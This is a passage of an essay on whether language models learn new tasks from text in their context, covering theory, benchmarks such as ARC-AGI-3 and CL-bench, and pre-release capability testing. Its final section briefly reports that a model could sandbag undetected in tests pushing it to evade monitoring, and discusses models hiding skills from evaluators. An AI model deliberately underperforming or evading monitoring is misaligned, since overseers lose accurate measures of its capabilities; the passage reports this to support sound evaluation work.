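Of the additional expressions, 642 abbreviate ones that already fit. The other 159,700 expand to more than five primitives, so the learner could not have held them before. (Some of these are equivalent. If A stands for *abc*, then AA and A*abc* are the same.) The longest, with five names in a row, expands to fifteen primitives. If the learner also names that row, it can hold expressions that expand to even more.

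With unlimited memory, the names would add nothing, because the learner could always write the groups out in full. They increase only its practical expressive power, or what it can represent within its actual limits. Of the million sequences of six primitives, the two names bring at most 8,004 within reach, so a learner benefits only if it names groups that it will need. Rule and Piantadosi point to computer models, such as DreamCoder by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, that use Bayesian inference to choose which groups to name. When evidence guides the choice, the process looks like learning rather than triggering.

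Fodor admitted in 1975 that something similar happens when people learn a natural language. Practical limits matter to anyone who wants to know what a particular learner can do, though Fodor thought they were of no theoretical interest.

### A model that names its own procedures

Suppose a model is writing a long program in the unpublished language and repeatedly needs to find all the bank transactions in a list that came after the latest withdrawal. The command `tarn` does part of this by searching a list backward for the first negative number. The model writes a forty-line routine around `tarn`, tests it until it works, and names it `since_last`. It can then find those transactions with a single line that calls the routine.

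Writing a routine once and then calling it saves room in the context window when the routine is used repeatedly. If the routine takes 400 tokens and each call takes five, ten uses take 450 tokens instead of 4,000, although a single use takes 405 instead of 400. Reusing the routine also reduces errors. If the model gets each line right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it will write ten full copies without a mistake about three times in 10,000. Once the routine works, the model will get ten one-line calls right 82% of the time.

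Chunking may explain why Sharma and colleagues' library of helpers improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's Brainfuck score but their written advice did not. The helpers were ready-made units. With only the advice, Sonnet still had to build everything itself. GPT-5.4 was closer to the learner in the example, because it wrote its own Python programs to generate Brainfuck, while Sonnet's helpers came from the researchers.

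The comparison with human chunking is imperfect. People keep their chunks in long-term memory, which frees short-term memory for other things. A model's definition of `since_last` takes up room in the context window unless the harness saves it to a file, in which case it becomes persistent memory that someone may need to monitor. Naming a procedure saves the model computation only if something else carries the procedure out. The model needs only the result when an interpreter runs `since_last`, but if it has to predict the result itself, it must still do the work that the name stands for.

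### What transformers can compute with and without written steps

A transformer does the same amount of work on a given context whether the next token is easy or hard to determine, because the text always passes through the same number of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what this allows. Under common assumptions, a transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve when their depth stays fixed and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input.

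TC⁰ includes multiplying, dividing and sorting whole numbers. Most computer scientists believe it excludes some problems that an ordinary computer solves quickly, though nobody had proved this when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether any path connects two points in a network. Another example is tracking five cups through a long series of swaps. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that running code often requires this sort of tracking, because each instruction acts on the results of earlier ones. A model could therefore understand every command in a program and still be unable to give the program's output straight away.

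Writing out intermediate steps helps because the model can read its earlier results and continue from them. The table lists the main results that Kolaitis and Sengupta report for an input of length *n*.

| Written steps allowed | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log *n* | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | Only problems that take at most about *n*² steps on a Turing machine |
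| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

Some of these proofs use an idealized form of attention, and most let numerical precision grow with the length of the input. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) also cites a proof that "prompting is Turing complete", meaning that a single fixed transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt. This is an example of Turing's answer to his own puzzle. But a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them.

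Real models also have fixed precision. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that no single transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with written reasoning. As the text grows, the numbers that mark each token's position begin to repeat, and small attention weights round down to zero. Others have proved universality at constant precision under different assumptions, so the answer depends on how a theorist models the transformer. Either way, a real context window is finite, and no system with finite memory is strictly universal.

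Qiao and colleagues also proved that transformers become universal when they run in a loop with an external memory that can grow without limit. In their experiments, one call to a model chose the next operation in an arithmetic expression, another call carried it out, and a tool wrote the result back into the expression. The tool did no arithmetic and gave no feedback. On expressions with thirty operations, the loop raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air, compared with the same models reasoning in a single response. On short expressions it sometimes did worse, because each extra call could introduce a mistake. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from how the surrounding software divided the work and stored the results.

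### Having a concept by degrees

In the last step of their argument, Rule and Piantadosi ask how much information a learner still needs to acquire a concept, instead of whether it has the concept. They measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

They compare several word processors, all of which can display any text that someone types. Specifying the text of *The Hobbit* takes about 587,000 bits, after allowing for the predictability of English. With a plain word processor, the user has to supply nearly all of them. Another program has a button that displays the whole book, so the user supplies almost nothing. A third has nineteen unlabeled buttons, one per chapter, which the user has to press in the right order. There are 19! possible orders, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁷, so the user must supply log₂ 19! ≈ 57 bits.

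Let *T*(*c*) be the total information needed to specify a concept *c*, and *R*(*c*) the information that the learner must extract from its environment to select and represent it. Then

degree of possession of *c* = *T*(*c*) − *R*(*c*)

The program with nineteen buttons possesses 587,000 − 57 = 586,943 bits of the book, or about 99.99%. Possession is zero if the learner must get everything from outside, and negative if the learner's existing habits get in the way. Rule and Piantadosi suggest this may happen when people used to everyday space and time try to learn relativity. If a learner could never form the concept, *R*(*c*) is infinite.

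By this measure, what Fodor dismissed as mere belief fixation increases the degree to which a learner has a concept. Picking out a hypothesis with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a task with a prior of 0.0001 takes 13.3 bits. In the earlier case of a learner choosing among tasks, twenty examples raised that probability to 92.7%, so picking out the task then took only 0.1 bits.

A small number of missing bits can still be hard to find. Someone who pressed the nineteen buttons blindly and learned only at the end whether the order was right might need 10¹⁷ attempts. If the program reported after each press whether that chapter came next, 190 presses would always be enough. The feedback supplies the 57 bits a little at a time, much as an interpreter's error messages gradually supply what a model needs to learn a programming language.

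### Measuring elicitation and teaching in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, apply a measure of the same form to language models. They define a task's complexity, *C*, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. The information that a model with weights θ contains about the task is the amount by which access to the model shortens that program:

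*I*(task; θ) = *C*(task) − *C*(task | θ)

The program can contain a prompt, examples for further training, or extra weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the tested models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% after the first stage of training. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%.

They also compared models at different stages of training. With a randomly initialized Olmo3-7B, no program they tried scored above 1.1% on GSM8K. After the main training on text, the best score was 67.6%. By this measure, an untrained network contains almost nothing useful about the task, even if every ability is a possible setting of its weights, as Fodor's reasoning implies. Later training, which developers use to make a model follow instructions and solve problems, mostly made good performance easier to reach. SmolLM3's score had kept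 improving until programs reached about six gigabytes, but after this training, programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly helped. The later training data included GSM8K's own training problems, which may explain part of this change.

Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so these lengths are upper limits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also could not estimate *C*(task) without a model, so they could not calculate *I*. They also did not count the work of finding each program, which matters for the same reason as with the nineteen buttons.

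Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead measure how much a model learns from further training. Before the model trains on each example, they record how many bits it needs to encode the right answer, which is more when the model gave that answer a lower probability. They add up these bits and subtract the number the model would need after training to encode the answers to the same number of new examples. If the four answers in training take 8, 4, 2 and 2 bits, and the trained model needs 1 bit per new answer, the excess description length is 16 − 4 = 12 bits. With random labels, it is zero on average, because nothing the model memorizes helps it predict new labels.

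One example can be enough if the model already has the right rule among its candidates. Suppose it assigns equal probability to 1,024 rules, and only one of them answers "yes" to a given question. A "yes" then provides log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, which is enough to identify the rule. Teaching usually takes more examples. If a task requires fifty separate facts and each example shows one at random, the model needs about 225 examples on average to cover them all. Donoway and colleagues therefore expect the information gained per example to rise as a model being taught nears full coverage, whereas elicitation should produce most of its gains very early.

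Experiments support the distinction between elicitation and teaching. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach similar performance, and that in many cases a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit much of what a model could do. Controlled experiments tied the difference to whether the model had relevant knowledge beforehand. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. These results fit an earlier finding in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying capabilities and usually added a thin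 "wrapper" around them.

Most of this work changed the weights, so it is only indirect evidence about reading a manual. But the measure can be extended to text. With fixed weights, *C*(task | θ) stays the same, but adding a manual can reduce the information the model still lacks. For a previously unpublished language, the manual may supply many of the missing bits, and in that respect reading it is more like teaching than elicitation.

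### Whether this only redefines possession

A follower of Fodor could object that Rule and Piantadosi answer him by redefining "possession". Fodor asked how a mind becomes able to think of something at all. Rule and Piantadosi measure how easily a mind can pick out a thought that, by their own account, it could always have expressed. Fodor never denied that experience affects how easily it can do this. The mind might also gain the missing bits through triggering, without any reasoning.

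Rule and Piantadosi reply that Bayesian inference is a rational use of evidence and that it directly changes how many bits a learner needs, so triggering is not the only way to supply them. They also say they are not "defining the problem away", because the old terms were never clear. They borrow a test from the philosopher David Chalmers that bans the disputed words to see what disagreement is left. Rey and Carey's disagreement about what children "possess" disappears under this test, but how much information a learner needs before and after an experience remains a real question.

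The reply works better for chunking than for the measure of possession. Whatever "possession" means, a learner limited to five symbols could form those 159,700 expressions only after it named its two groups. The measure is easier to dispute, because by that measure the nineteen-button program possesses nearly all of *The Hobbit* even if nobody ever presses the buttons in the right order.

A measure based on the shortest program also ignores how long that program takes to run. Suppose a model works out `since_last` from the manual on its own. Its weights, the manual and the request already determined the routine, apart from any random choices of tokens, so writing it down adds almost no information. By that measure, a model that has only read the manual scores about the same as one that has also written the routine, even if only the second can finish the program before its context window is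 full.

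## Experiments on whether models learn or select tasks in context

We can define a new capability in theory, but we need experiments to find out what a model does with the text it reads. Early experiments changed a familiar task in a way that training was unlikely to have covered, then gave a model examples of the changed version. More recent ones give the model a long rulebook or an unfamiliar game. The recent results deserve more weight because models improved a great deal between 2024 and late 2026.

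### Three hypotheses and their predictions

*What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three explanations of how a model comes to perform a task after reading examples of it.

According to the task-selection hypothesis, a model learns tasks during training and uses the examples in its prompt only to identify which one to perform. Similarly, a pianist who hears two bars of a sonata she already knows can play on from there. Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account is a well-known version of this hypothesis.

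The meta-learning hypothesis is that training gives the model a general learning procedure, perhaps something like the gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues found in small transformers. The model applies it to whatever examples it gets, so the task need not resemble anything in its training.

Li and colleagues prefer an explanation between these, which we can call composition. The examples lead the model to chain together tasks it already knows, and the resulting chain may be new to it.

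Suppose a model has to read film reviews and answer "lamp" if the review is favorable and "river" if it isn't. It could judge the review and then rename its judgment. If *p* is the review, *s* the judgment and *r* the response, then

P(*r* | *p*) = Σ P(*r* | *s*) × P(*s* | *p*)

where the sum runs over the possible judgments. If the model judges correctly 90% of the time and renames correctly 95% of the time, its answer is right when both steps succeed or both fail, which happens 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of the time. A model that works this way should do worse at the whole task when the renaming is hard for it.

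The hypotheses make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter tampers with the examples.

| Change to the examples | Task selection | General learning procedure | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels, so that many are wrong | Little harm | Serious harm | Little harm if the model falls back on a task it knows |
| Replace the labels with arbitrary words | Guessing | Success | Success if the model can do the renaming |
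| Replace the words of the inputs with arbitrary words | Guessing | Success | Guessing, unless the model can undo the replacement |

In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues shuffled the labels on the examples, so that a glowing review might be labeled "negative". Performance hardly changed, and Li and colleagues cite this as the main experimental support for task selection. A model that was learning the task from the examples should have done much worse, since the labels no longer had any connection to the reviews. But a model already knows what "negative" means and can judge a review without help. The result shows that a model may not need correct labels for a task it knows, but it doesn't settle what the model does with a task it doesn't know.

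### Arbitrary labels and scrambled inputs

Li and colleagues tested this with Llama 2, a family of open-weight models from 2023. The models had to sort customer and film reviews by sentiment, and news stories by topic. The researchers replaced each label with a randomly chosen token. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about a billion ways to rename two labels, and its training is very unlikely to have included the renaming used in the prompt.

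With only a few examples, the largest model (70 billion weights) scored near chance. With more examples, its score rose above 80%, and on film reviews and news it eventually scored as well as it did with the ordinary labels. Even the smallest model (7 billion weights) scored well above chance with 32 examples.

The researchers next left the labels unchanged and replaced the words of the reviews according to a fixed rule. The labels could still be predicted from the altered reviews. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, scored about 50% when trained only on token counts from the same examples, compared with 41% for random guessing. The 70-billion-weight model stayed at or below chance, even with as many examples as its context window could hold.

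Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with a general learning procedure should have found the scrambled task about as easy as the relabeled one, since each applies a substitution to either the inputs or the outputs of the original task. They therefore rejected meta-learning as well as task selection.

Another experiment tested the renaming step by itself. The model saw pairs such as "positive" and "lamp", and had to complete a pair that was already in its context. A linear model trained by gradient descent did this almost perfectly. Llama 2 averaged 93% on the sentiment labels and 94% on the news topics, but only 60% on a set with many more categories. How hard a renaming was for the linear model did not correlate significantly with how hard it was for Llama 2, which is evidence against the idea that Llama 2 was internally fitting a linear model.

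The positive evidence for composition is that Llama 2 tended to do better at the full task when it did better at the renaming alone, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.42 across 500 random renamings. It also did better with sensible renamings. On the set with many categories, it scored 96% when each label became a synonym and 85% when each became an antonym.

Li and colleagues then tried to explain how a model could compose a seemingly arbitrary renaming from steps it already knows. "Adamant" is a synonym of "firm", which is a synonym of "company", so two familiar steps lead from "adamant" to "company". Longer chains produced pairings such as "positive" with "tang". The model still learned these pairings on the sentiment labels, scoring above 90%, though it generally did worse as the chains got longer.

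Composition is a reasonable explanation of these results, but there are others. A correlation of 0.42 accounts for only 18% of the variation, and it could arise because some tokens are hard for the model to produce in any task. Any learner biased toward meaningful labels would also find synonyms easier. The composition explanation is also hard to refute, because a long enough chain of synonyms connects almost any two words, so it could account for nearly any renaming the model learned.

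The argument against a general learning procedure is even weaker. English readers would also struggle to learn from reviews with every word swapped for another, but that wouldn't show that people can't learn. People learn from what they understand of a text, and a model may similarly rely on representations built during training. The scrambled reviews are therefore evidence only against a procedure that treats all input alike, and a model could still have a general procedure that needs text it can interpret. The scrambled task was also barely learnable from so few examples, since logistic regression beat guessing by only nine points.

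The success with arbitrary labels is more informative. It rules out the simple form of task selection, unless "give the label that similar examples have" counts as a task the model learned in training. But that task is itself a way of learning from examples, so anyone who counts it has more or less accepted meta-learning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are "a bit more vibes-based than we would have liked" and that models larger than Llama 2 might behave differently.

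### Learning defined as reliability on new data

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, approaches the question through a formal definition. It comes from a branch of computer science that studies "probably approximately correct" learning. Suppose a learner sees examples drawn from a distribution *D* and then answers new items drawn from a distribution *E*. It has learned the task if

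P(error rate on *E* ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where ε and δ are small tolerances chosen in advance. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner must have at least a 95% chance of getting 90% or more of the answers right. In the standard definition, the new items come from the same distribution as the examples. De Wynter is stricter and requires the learner to succeed when they come from a different one.

This definition doesn't require a learner to change its weights. A frozen model together with its prompt can therefore count as a learner, and de Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense. Experiments are needed to determine how well it learns.

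The experiments tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, and each model made 1.89 million predictions. The nine tasks included deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of zeros, checking a route through a maze, and calculating a vending machine's balance after a series of purchases. De Wynter generated the items artificially, often with made-up symbols, so that the models had to rely on the prompt rather than memory. He also mislabeled 5% of the items, so a model that had learned a task would score 95%.

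On average, accuracy was highest with 50 to 100 examples, many more than the handful people usually put in a prompt. The models effectively solved the task of finding a fixed pattern of letters in a string, averaging 94%. They averaged at most 63% on checking a complete route through a maze, even though a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states can do either task. They got the vending machine's balance right only 16% of the time, and more examples hardly helped.

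In another condition, de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words. The models did badly at first, but with enough examples they came close to their accuracy with real instructions, so they must have worked out the task from the examples. That is some evidence of learning, although a model could also have recognized a textbook problem, such as counting zeros, from its examples alone.

Accuracy fell as the test items departed from the examples, for instance when the mazes changed size. The loss averaged only a few percentage points, but it was largest when models wrote out their reasoning, especially for GPT-4o, apparently because they copied features of the examples that no longer applied. De Wynter takes this as a sign that in-context learning is not robust, and by his strict definition he is right. But all the ordinary classifiers he trained on the same data also got worse on unfamiliar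 items, except on the zero-counting task, so this kind of fragility doesn't distinguish adapting in context from training.

All four models belong to the GPT-4 generation. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He expected them to do better but to show the same inconsistency between similar tasks.

### Rules and facts found only in the context

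CL-bench, the benchmark by Dou and colleagues on which GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks in February 2026, includes more than invented laws and programming languages. Some of its contexts explain the mechanics of a new game or the steps in a product manual. In others, the model has to discover regularities in data or simulate a system.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) examines why models find the benchmark hard. Its contexts average 10,400 tokens and run up to 65,000. Of the requirements that an answer has to meet, 72% are stated outright in the context. Another 21% follow from patterns for checking whether something is valid, and only 2% appear solely through an example. Fewer than 0.5% cannot be derived from the context.

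The context usually contained the information the models needed, and most of the benchmark's tasks test whether models can apply a rule they have read rather than infer one. Twelve methods for helping models learn from a context, tested in July 2026, gave only limited gains over putting the whole text in the prompt.

A model can follow most of the rules and still score low here. The 1,899 tasks have 31,592 requirements, or nearly 17 each. A model that met each requirement with 92% probability, independently of the others, would meet all 17 only about a quarter of the time. Such a model would be unreliable for deciding a legal case even though it had picked up most of the legal code.

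Simple task selection can't explain the successes, because the one model tested without the contexts solved almost none of the tasks. Composition explains them quite well, because training gives a model plenty of practice in reading a rule and applying it to a case, and the context supplies the rule.

Human languages provide a similar test. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave models a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesia and almost no text on the internet, and asked for translations. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the book in its context, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues then tested the parts of the book separately and found that almost all of the benefit came from its translated example sentences rather than its explanations of the grammar.

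Those models are now far out of date, and current ones may use the explanations much better. But the finding suggests that a model that succeeds after reading a manual may have learned from its examples while making little use of its rules. It could then fail on a construction that the manual explains but never illustrates.

### Games without instructions

A harder test is to have the model work out the rules itself. ARC-AGI-3 (Chollet, March 2026) is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. They require no language and no knowledge of the world beyond very basic ideas, such as what an object is.

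At each turn in ARC-AGI-3, the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody tells it what the cells represent, what the actions do or how to win. It has to act, see what changes, guess at the rules and revise its guesses.

The score depends on how many actions a model takes to complete each level, compared with people playing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as they did. The test therefore measures how much experience a model needs, as well as whether it succeeds. People can solve all of the games, but the best model at launch scored 0.5%.

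By December, models had largely mastered the test. The table gives results from Zeng and colleagues, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the other setup, the software also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions.

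| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The weights are the same in both columns, so the large differences come from what the model could still use from earlier in the game. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning its settings allowed. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% on every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. Its notes evidently left out much of what it had worked out about a game, so in the standard setup it had to continue with less information.

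GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and on 96% of the levels the model needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. On average it needed about half as many. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to remain a weakness even in models that could solve the games.

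The model's notes give some idea of how it did this. It recorded objects, positions and rules in a shorthand it made up for each game. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to describe a series of changes to two mechanisms it identified by color. This resembles the chunking that Rule and Piantadosi describe.

When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, the model built tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it started with a program for finding its way, added rules for combat, and then modeled how the patrols moved. Another of its programs compared predictions with what happened. The human players had no such tools, so the result reflects the model and its software together.

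In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the model builds symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar games, which he had long argued AI systems needed to do. He questions how robust this ability is and expects it to work best where a program can check the answer. He also complains that outsiders know little about how the system works internally.

### How much of the learning the software does

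In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored very differently on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark under different settings, with no change to its weights. In the standard setup, it scored 7.8% on the games that ARC Prize withholds for testing and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long sessions. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

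According to The Decoder, these settings raised its score to 38.3%, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The two models ran under different conditions. Chollet thought this was acceptable as long as companies clearly report their settings and costs.

Zeng and colleagues got much further with their own software, Schema, which has the model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. When a prediction fails, the model revises the program. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 99%. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers replayed any game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. But the replays can explain only a small part of the rise from 13% to 95%.

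According to the meta-learning hypothesis, the model itself contains a general learning procedure. Schema's designers wrote that sort of procedure into the software as a cycle of guessing, testing and revising, and the model supplied the guesses. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra went through a similar cycle with much less help. The procedure can therefore be in the weights, in the surrounding software or partly in each, and we can't tell which from a score for the whole system.

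Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent whose learning is unusually visible. It uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model that Frieder compressed to run on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tries a few actions at a time to test an idea about a game. It saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that remain available after its context window fills up.

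The system scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard in December 2026. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, so anything the agent found out about a particular game was in its context and files. However, one of the two versions entered in the contest switched after six hours to weights trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good results.

The agent is a very clear example of what Fodor meant by learning through testing hypotheses. It writes down each hypothesis before testing it, and every hypothesis combines terms the model already understood. Yet the agent becomes able to play games that it couldn't play at the start.

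### New tasks made from old parts

These results are hard to reconcile with simple task selection. A model that recognized a game from its training would not need to explore it first, and the rules that GPT-6 Astra recorded were specific to each game. Choosing between composition and a general learning procedure is harder. A model can learn in training to explore, guess a rule and check it, so this procedure may itself be one of the tasks that the model composes, in which case the two hypotheses describe the same behavior.

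Suppose training has left a model with 1,000 tasks that it can perform in any order. There are then a billion possible chains of three tasks. Choosing a single task takes about 10 bits of information, and choosing a chain takes about 30. Such a chain is old in the sense that the model could already perform every step, and would have performed them in that order if an earlier prompt had led it to. But the model may never have performed those steps together, and it needed 30 bits from its context to find the right combination, so the chain is also partly new.

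Both descriptions are correct, so no benchmark score can decide between them. A benchmark also cannot show that a model has acquired a new primitive. Any task that a computer can perform breaks down into simple steps, so a follower of Fodor can always describe a success as a new arrangement of old parts. This is especially easy with ARC-AGI-3, because Chollet deliberately built the games from ideas that every player already has.

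An experiment can show where the missing information came from. When a model fails without a text and succeeds with it, as on CL-bench, the text made the difference. Changing the text is a stricter check. If a tester reverses one rule in a manual and the model's programs change to match, the model is using that rule and not a similar one it remembers from another language. A game that changed its rules halfway through would show how readily the model abandons a conclusion it has already recorded.

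Records of how a model reached its answer can also help. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote out a correct strategy for each public game. Coding agents then compared the models' reasoning with that strategy to find where the models went wrong, and a person checked the findings. This can distinguish a model that understood a game's mechanism from one that reached the exit by chance, if the model's written reasoning reflects how it chose its moves.

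High scores on ARC-AGI-3 show less than they may seem to. Its games always respond to the same action in the same way, and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize itself points out that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A developer may also have trained a model on many similar puzzles. The model would still have had to find the rules of each new game, but its score would be weaker evidence of how it would cope with an unfamiliar laboratory or company.

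Low scores are even less conclusive. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games, but the same weights could learn the games' rules with better software around them.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will contain tasks that require a model to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Its designers will have to decide how different an idea must be from the ideas it builds on to count as new.

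## What each view implies for testing capabilities before release

Developers test a model before release partly to find out how much harm it could do, so they need an upper limit on its performance rather than a typical score. In-context adaptation makes that limit hard to estimate, because users may supply text that the testers never tried. How testers should respond depends on whether such text draws out an ability the model already has or gives it a new one.

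### A capability evaluation in four steps

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Josh Clymer defines a capability evaluation as one that produces a number that a model's score on some measure of risk should not exceed in a particular deployment. A deployment is a model and the setting in which people use it.

Suppose the invented programming language controls the pumps at a waterworks, and a developer worries that a model will write control programs for people who have no right to run them. Clymer's procedure has four steps:

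1. The developer chooses a measure of risk, such as how many working programs an unauthorized user could get in a month.
2. The developer builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or covers an easier part of it. Here it could be a hundred programming problems and a simulator to run the answers.
3. The developer elicits the model's best performance on the proxy task.
4. From that performance, the developer estimates a limit on the original measure.

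Elicitation gives an upper limit on a model's capabilities only if nobody outside will get more from the model than the testers did. In human-bounding elicitation, one of two versions Clymer distinguishes, testers estimate how far a person could take the model by prompting it, training it further or building software around it. A red team, a group of testers acting as attackers, stands in for such people, and the limit is credible if the team has more labor and skill than they do. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch any terrorist acting alone. Although they don't outmatch the whole open-source community, they can use everything it publishes, just as the terrorist can.

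Generalization-bounding elicitation deals with behavior that testing didn't bring out but that something in the model's input might. It covers the case where the model comes across the manual in a company's files while doing another job, whereas human-bounding elicitation covers the case where a user pastes the manual into a request. Testers can prepare for both by supplying the manual themselves, if they have it.

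In practice, testers either prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained not to refuse, or fine-tune the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. Both methods can miss capabilities. A model may do best with strategies that no human would think to demonstrate. Clymer mentions AI agents that checked their scores on a set of research problems about eight times as often as human experts did. A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the model, reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring.

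Clymer limits his analysis to stationary deployments, in which neither the model nor its environment changes. He suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of short stationary ones and repeating the tests as conditions change. This works only while the model stays on the developer's own secure servers, because the developer can't take back weights that people have downloaded.

An agent that keeps notes can change in performance during deployment, even if its weights never change. Suppose its notes raise its pass rate from 2% by three percentage points a week, and the developer can tolerate any rate below 20%. The agent will reach 20% in six weeks, so the developer must test it more often than every six weeks and leave enough time to act on the results.

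Clymer also worries that models may acquire abilities in context that fine-tuning can't bring out. For example, a model might learn during training how to learn over several days, and turn out to be able to learn over a month as well. Developers may be unable to train it on month-long tasks, because the standard training methods for models that carry a changing internal state work badly over long sequences. A month of use could then bring out an ability that fine-tuning had not.

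Experiments on ordinary language models suggest that this worry is reasonable. Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents gained more from records of earlier attempts than from weight updates, whereas Chargeishvili's model gained more from retraining than from a guide in its context. A tester who tries only one method therefore can't assume that the other wouldn't do better.

Researchers can check an elicitation method by training a model to hide a skill they know it has and seeing whether the method recovers it. But Clymer points out that this only works for performance someone has already observed. For example, if nobody has seen a model learn over a month, researchers can't check whether a method would reveal that ability.

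### Which pass rate belongs in the report

Let *C*(θ, *c*) be a model's score on a task when its weights are θ and its context is *c*. Testers try a set of contexts *T*, and the model will meet a set of contexts *U* in use. The best score in testing is an upper limit on the score in use only if

max *C*(θ, *c*) over *T* ≥ max *C*(θ, *c*) over *U*

Before release, testers need to have tried at least one context that helps the model as much as any context people will later use. They don't have to foresee every context.

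Suppose the model solves 2% of the waterworks problems without the manual and 60% with it. (These figures are invented.) Its success rate in ordinary use also depends on how often the manual is included. If one session in ten includes it, the average is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8%.

The 2% figure is wrong as an upper limit if any user can get the manual. The 60% figure is better, but it holds only if nothing else given to the model in use helps it more than the manual does, and a set of worked programs or the notes from an earlier session might. Reporting 60% alone would also leave out that the waterworks can greatly reduce its risk by keeping the manual private. The report should therefore give both figures and state which context produced each.

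Evaluators should also report how many attempts the model had. If the model has the same 2% chance on every attempt at a problem, and the simulator shows which programs work, then fifty attempts without the manual have a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% chance of producing at least one success, slightly better than one attempt with the manual. Real attempts are rarely this independent, since a model that misunderstands a command will probably misunderstand it again, but an attacker with a simulator can still try many times.

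The case is harder when the manual is written after the model's release. *U* then includes a text that the testers could not have tried, and the accounts of in-context adaptation imply different approaches to testing.

### From theories of adaptation to test plans

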